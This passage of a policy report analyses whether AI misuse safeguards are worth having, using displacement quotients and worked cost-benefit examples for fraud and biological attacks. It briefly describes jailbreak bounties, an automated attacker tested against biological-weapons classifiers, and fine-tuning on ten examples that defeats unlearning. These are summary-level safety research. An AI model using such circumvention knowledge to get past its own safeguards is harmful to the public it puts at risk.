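The most damaging mistake is to use a control that the misuse may move to. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types* describes a hypothetical project to protect women over 60 from purse thieves in a shopping centre, with women aged 45 to 59 as the control. If the thieves switch to the younger women, thefts from that group rise. The evaluator then concludes that thefts from the older women would have risen too without the project, so displacement makes the project look more effective. In the worked example, using B as the control would mean expecting A to grow from 200 to 260. The countermeasure would then appear to have prevented 140 incidents, when it prevented 80 and displaced 30 of them. The manual suggests using a less similar control, such as thefts of men's wallets.

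Diffusion of benefits causes the opposite error. If B had fallen from 100 to 80 because of the countermeasure, an evaluator using B as the control would expect A to fall to 160 and would credit the countermeasure with preventing 40 incidents instead of 100. An AI company that compares itself with its closest rival risks both errors. A more distant control, or the average of several, is safer.

Offending can also move to places where nobody counts it. If 40 more incidents in the example had moved to open-weight models on private computers, the true quotient would be −0.875 and the net reduction only 10. Evaluators can at least work out how much unseen offending would cancel the measured reduction. Here it would take 50 incidents, or 17 if each did three times the harm. They can then judge whether that many is plausible, using evidence from forum posts and seized devices about the tools offenders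 use.

Better detection can make misuse appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose a rival chatbot has 200 incidents both before and after the countermeasure, but its detection rate improves from 50% to 65%. Its recorded misuse rises from 100 to 130, as B's does in the worked example, even though no offenders moved. Better detection can also hide a drop in misuse on the safeguarded model. If real misuse there falls from 400 to 240 while detection improves from 50% to 75%, recorded misuse falls only from 200 to 180.

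To keep counts comparable when a detector changes, a company can run the old detector alongside the new one for a while, or run the new one on old conversations if it has kept them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* mentions a 30-day retention requirement for Fable 5. A company that deleted its records after 30 days could not run a new detector on conversations from the previous year. Police data have similar breaks. Milwaukee's police changed their computer system in early 2005, and Cahill had to estimate the three missing months before the change.

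A countermeasure's effect can fade or grow over time. If a safeguard cuts misuse from 20 incidents a month to 5 in the first month, 10 in the second and 15 in the third, and misuse then returns to 20 because offenders have learned to get round it, an evaluator would find a 50% fall after three months but only a 12.5% fall after a year. In Milwaukee, by contrast, the reduction in crime grew over time. An average over the whole period hides such changes, so the evaluator should report results for several periods, chosen in advance. Evaluators need weekly figures for booter attacks, which recovered within about six weeks of the largest seizure.

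The method works worst for rare and severe harm. Wheeler advises leaving out any type of crime with fewer than five cases in any group or period, however large its weight. If an offence with a weight of 1,000 goes from one case to two, it adds 1,000 units to total harm and can determine the result, even though a change of one case means almost nothing. A year with no cases is compatible with a true average of up to three a year, so it doesn't prove safety. For harms such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, the evaluator has to rely on failed attempts, tests of what the models can do, and close study of the few known cases, and should report this evidence separately from the quotient.

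## How to decide whether a misuse safeguard is worth having

An AI company usually has to choose a model's safeguards before release, when there is no displacement to measure. The company can test how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold up. But the decision also depends on what refused users will do next, which the usual tests don't measure.

### What developers and government testers measure

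Refusal tests put harmful requests to a model and grade the answers. In the fraud tests that Mai and colleagues ran at the UK's AI Security Institute, 67.5% of answers were refusals or offered no more than a basic web search would. Another 7.5% gave detailed guidance of a kind normally found only in specialised communities, compared with 10.7% for the two models altered to stop refusing. The altered models had a much larger lead in producing finished scam material. This suggests that safeguards block ready-made material better than they block information, although the altered models may have had less information to give.

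Other tests measure how well a safeguard resists attack. Anthropic pays bounties to outsiders who find "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated attacker that the company built and compared with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. Anthropic reports that the automated attacker met its goal of matching or exceeding everything the bounty hunters had collectively found. This should help the company find weaknesses before outsiders do. But by this measure the classifiers succeed when a would-be attacker gives up on Claude, even if that person gets the same help elsewhere.

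A related measure is the time and skill needed to defeat a safeguard. For open-weight models, both can be very small. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The delay a safeguard causes also depends on how soon the offender could get help from another model. If one model's safeguard takes 40 hours to defeat and a rival's takes two, the first adds at most two hours of delay.

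Uplift studies compare what people can do with a model and without it, so the result depends on what the people without it are allowed to use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, uses the same baseline for its middle tier of biological risk. A model can show large uplift over 2021 tools even if rivals already offer the same help, so the result shows how dangerous the capability is but not how much difference one company's refusal would make.

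Developers are also trying to combine such evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments, like those used in aviation, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI lists three claims that a safety case for misuse could rest on: users can't get the dangerous help, monitors will catch them before they do much harm, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which covers training models rather than their misuse, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

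All this evidence covers either one model at a time or, in the case of Mai and colleagues, several models side by side. None of it tracks whether users refused by one model move to another. OpenAI comes closest, because its safety advisers must consider which rival models have reached the same danger level and how well their makers protect them. This identifies where refused users could go but doesn't measure how many would.

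### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. If a scammer can already get equally good help from five other chatbots, a sixth adds little risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the consultancy Concordia AI, bases the amount of testing an open-weight model needs on its marginal risk. Models that exceed the best closed models need the most testing, and those well behind need much less. The framework also notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

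Small marginal risks can add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the total risk by 5% over its level just before the release, the total rises by 63%, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it can attribute to a new model danger that would exist without that model.

OpenAI compares risk against two baselines. It tracks a danger only if people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. But when its advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk from other companies' current models, which changes as those companies release new ones.

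The *Preparedness Framework* also has a clause for when a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause.

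The clause dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force, though it may not be for long. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, still uses the framework's danger levels and places the model at the highest level for hacking.

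Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July, as current in early December.

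The current policy lets Anthropic argue that the risks from its own systems "are relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed" by others. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

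This gives Anthropic a way to justify going ahead despite high risk, but it doesn't specifically permit weakening a safeguard after a rival's release. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, regardless of competitors.

Both companies wrote their clauses for harms more severe than ordinary fraud. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and Anthropic's policy covers the most serious catastrophes. A developer deciding whether to refuse to help romance scammers can use the same reasoning, but these policies don't require it to explain or publish the decision.

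### Pointless cost or a race to the bottom

Supporters of such clauses argue that a safeguard everyone can avoid burdens honest users for no benefit. For example, a biologist whom one company wrongly refuses loses an afternoon of work, while a terrorist can use another company's model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company also warned in its earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. On this view, the new wording makes an existing condition explicit.

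*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But it warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Outsiders would struggle to tell an excuse from a good reason. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that nobody can verify whether companies carry out their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work.

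An invented example shows how each developer can reason correctly and still contribute to a bad result. Two developers, A and B, offer equally useful models. Each model has 500 offenders using it, and each offender does one unit of harm. If only one developer adds a safeguard, 90% of the offenders it refuses move to the other model and the rest stop. If both add one, 30% of all offenders find an open-weight model that works as well, and the rest stop. Each safeguard does the equivalent of 200 units of harm to honest users.

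| Who has a safeguard | Harm from misuse | Cost to honest users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Only A, or only B | 950 | 200 | 1,150 |
| Both | 300 | 400 | 700 |

The first safeguard prevents only 50 units of harm and costs 200, so it makes things worse by itself. The second prevents another 650 for the same cost. An evaluator who tests either safeguard while the other developer has none will correctly conclude that it is not worth having on its own, even though the two together would cut the total of harm and cost by 30%.

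If both have safeguards and B removes its own, the total rises from 700 to 1,150. If A follows, the total falls to 1,000, which is the saving that supporters of the clause have in mind. A can also argue that it has met OpenAI's conditions, since its decision raises the harm from misuse by only about 5%, and even a token safeguard would be more protective than B's complete lack of one. The clause permits A's small step but not B's earlier, much more damaging one, though B may have justified that step by pointing to a third developer.

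If A drops its safeguard because B did, it also removes B's reason to restore its own. While A keeps its safeguard, B can lower the total by 450 by restoring its own. Once A has dropped its safeguard too, doing so would raise the total by 150 unless A also restored its safeguard. A should therefore keep its safeguard if the chance that this leads B to restore its own is greater than one in three. A lower chance is enough if B would restore its safeguard soon and keep it for years.

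However, if B removed its safeguard to attract customers who dislike refusals, it would gain less if it expected A to do the same. A credible promise to match a rival might therefore discourage the rival from removing its safeguard first. This works only on a competitor that wants those customers, so it wouldn't deter one that publishes its model for free and doesn't mind who uses it.

Conditional promises can also increase safety. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protection, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If both developers in the example made such a promise about safeguards and could check each other's safeguards, they could reach 700. Anthropic's promise covers only models that could automate most AI research, and the company admits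 that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds.

### A procedure for choosing

The net benefit of a countermeasure over a year is

*H* × (1 − *m₁r₁* − *m₂r₂* − …) − *C*

where *H* is the harm it blocks, each *m* is the share of blocked offending that moves to a particular alternative, each *r* is the harm done there compared with the original, and *C* is the cost. An *r* of 0.5 means that the offender does half as much harm as before. The offenders who give up don't appear, because they do no further harm.

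*H* should include all the harm that the blocked offenders would have done with the model, because the formula separately subtracts the harm they can still do without it. If an evaluator defines *H* as the model's uplift over older tools, that harm has already been removed, and the formula would subtract it twice.

The shares that move are the hardest to estimate. Estimates can start from earlier cases in which offenders lost access to a model or another supplier, and from the weighted displacement quotient of a similar safeguard. Tests like those of Mai and colleagues can help estimate *r* for another model.

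The drawbacks of a safeguard include the honest work it delays or prevents and the expense of running it, which can be considerable. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

The developer should first calculate the safeguard's net benefit assuming that rivals don't change their own safeguards. If it is positive, the developer can act alone. If it is negative only because users would switch to a few other companies, joint action may make it positive, and the developer should repeat the calculation assuming that those companies join. If most users would switch to open-weight models or need no AI at all, safeguards can do little, and protecting the likely victims may help more. If offenders can choose among many tools and victims but nearly all offenders need the same few organisations to finish the crime, the best place to act is at those organisations.

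### Common fraud

Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to write scam messages, and new refusals would block £6 million of losses a year. Of the blocked fraud, 80% moves to other models that work 95% as well, 10% goes back to handwritten messages and does half the harm, and 10% stops. The harm that reappears is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 81% of the total. The refusals prevent the other 19%, or £1.14 million. They also wrongly stop five million honest requests, at a cost of 50p each, or £2.5 million. If the developer acts alone, the refusals cost about £1.4 million more than they save.

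If three rivals of the same size join, the four companies block £24 million of harm. Half of the blocked misuse moves to open-weight models that work 80% as well, a fifth goes back to writing without AI and does half as much harm, and the rest stops. Only 50% of the harm now reappears. The table compares this with two measures that don't involve AI companies, also using hypothetical figures.

| Option | Harm blocked | Share that reappears | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
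|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer refuses | £6m | 81% | £1.1m | £2.5m | −£1.4m |
| Four developers refuse | £24m | 50% | £12m | £10m | £2m |
| 10,000 small firms call back before paying new accounts | £4m | 50% | £2m | £1m | £1m |
| Every bank holds large first payments for a day | £30m | 30% | £21m | £8m | £13m |

The payment hold does best here because it also stops fraud committed without AI, and fraudsters can't get round it by switching chatbots. But if it delayed enough house purchases and urgent bills to cost £20 million, it would be worth less than joint refusals. The options can be combined, but their benefits can't simply be added, since two measures may stop the same fraud.

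The lone developer could also make its safeguard worthwhile by wrongly stopping fewer than about 2.3 million honest requests. For example, it could answer ambiguous requests and close accounts only after a pattern of messages that look like fraud. That might block less than £6 million, so the developer would have to recalculate both the benefit and the harm to honest users. For common offences, reducing that harm may be easier than persuading competitors to act.

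### Rare catastrophic misuse

The annual formula can be badly wrong for rare and extreme harms because it leaves out when people switch to another model. If everyone whom a safeguard refuses eventually finds an equally good model, the formula gives a benefit of zero, even though defenders may use the delay to make the attack harder.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that some group would attempt a biological attack as soon as a model could help it. The attempt would have a 20% chance of success now but a 5% chance in nine months, because more of the companies that make DNA to order would be screening orders by then. A successful attack would do $200 billion of harm. With a safeguard in place, the group would wait nine months for an unguarded model and then make its attempt.

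The safeguard reduces the chance of a successful attack by 0.01 × (0.20 − 0.05), or 0.15 percentage points. The expected benefit is $300 million, even though every offender in the example switches. If the safeguard costs researchers $50 million in lost work, it is worth having. A one in five chance that the group defeats the safeguard immediately would lower the benefit to $240 million, still more than the cost.

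The delay helps in this example only because defences improve. If the chance of success stayed at 20%, the attack would happen later but be just as likely to succeed. Delay also helps if offenders would otherwise try repeatedly, since each month without a suitable model means fewer attempts.

The delay ends when the first comparable model without safeguards, open or closed, becomes available. If a rival released one after three months, and defenders had made a third of their progress by then, the benefit would fall from $300 million to $100 million. Acting alone would still be worthwhile, but an agreement that restored the full nine months would be worth another $200 million. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about hacking. It describes a temporary "defender's window" in which AI can help people repair their systems before attackers have the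 same abilities, and calls for both government measures and collective action among developers.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its policy states that stopping development alone might make the world less safe, but leaves the company free to pause at any time. How much protection the pause provides depends on how soon others release models of similar ability and what defenders do in the meantime.

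Open-weight developers can gain time too, but only before they publish the weights. According to the open-weight framework, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights last.

The least certain number in the biological example is the 1% chance that such a group exists. The safeguard is worth having if that chance is above about 0.17%, but nobody can measure whether it is 1% or 0.1%. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. That makes a chance of zero implausible, but it doesn't show that anyone came close to a weapon.

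A sceptic can object that a large enough imagined catastrophe would justify any restriction. The best protection against this is to require a specific account of how the harm would happen, as OpenAI does before it tracks a danger, and then to report the lowest probability of that harm at which the safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People who disagree about the probability can at least see how their disagreement affects the decision. Giving vetted researchers access without the usual restrictions, as Anthropic does, reduces the safeguard's burden on legitimate research, so the decision depends less on a probability nobody knows.

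Companies that make DNA could be a bottleneck for biological attacks, much as banks are for fraud. A group that gets instructions from a model without safeguards may still need to order material. Checks on orders work regardless of which model the group used, but only against attacks that require such an order, and only at companies that do the checks. Because a single failure could do so much harm, it makes sense to have both order checks and model safeguards, even if each would seem barely worthwhile once the other was in place.

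### Who bears the displaced harm

A countermeasure can pass these tests and still make some people worse off. In the example at the start of this report, a voice check saved a large bank's customers £6 million and may have moved £2 million of losses to a smaller bank. A common assumption is that losing a pound hurts someone with a third of the income three times as much. If the smaller bank's customers have a third of the income of the large bank's customers, their £2 million loss counts as £6 million and cancels the gain.

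Weighting losses in this way treats fairness as part of the calculation, which implies that a large enough benefit to rich people can justify any loss to poor ones. Many people would reject that conclusion for the worst offences. If a measure against investment fraud led some offenders to blackmail children with fake sexual images instead, few would accept that recovering a thousand savings accounts made up for it.

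The opposite rule, forbidding any countermeasure that moves harm onto someone worse off, is too strict. Almost any lock might send a burglar to a poorer neighbour, but people are entitled to protect themselves, and the burglar is the one who does wrong. The rule would also harm the people it was meant to help if protection has to start with a few large organisations before it becomes cheap enough for everyone.

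Whether a safeguard may acceptably shift harm to new victims depends partly on how predictable those victims are. If displaced fraud could fall on anyone, everybody gains from the lower total risk and nobody has a special complaint, but if it will clearly fall on small schools or on people who bank by phone, they bear more risk for the sake of other people's safety without having agreed to it. It also depends on who makes the decision. A householder has no duty to guard the whole street, but a regulator is responsible for all bank customers, and an AI company whose model can be used against victims everywhere has a stronger duty than a householder to consider where refused users will go.

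The people who gain can often compensate those who lose. In the first example, the large bank's customers gain three times as much as the smaller bank's customers lose, so a levy on large banks could pay for checks at small ones or refund their defrauded customers. A refund doesn't undo months of worry, so prevention is better where possible. For harms that money can't repair, such as sexual images of children, whoever introduces the countermeasure should protect the likely new victims first, or at the same time. An organisation choosing between two countermeasures with similar net benefits should prefer the one that leaves fewer vulnerable people as the easiest remaining targets, even if it prevents slightly less harm in total.
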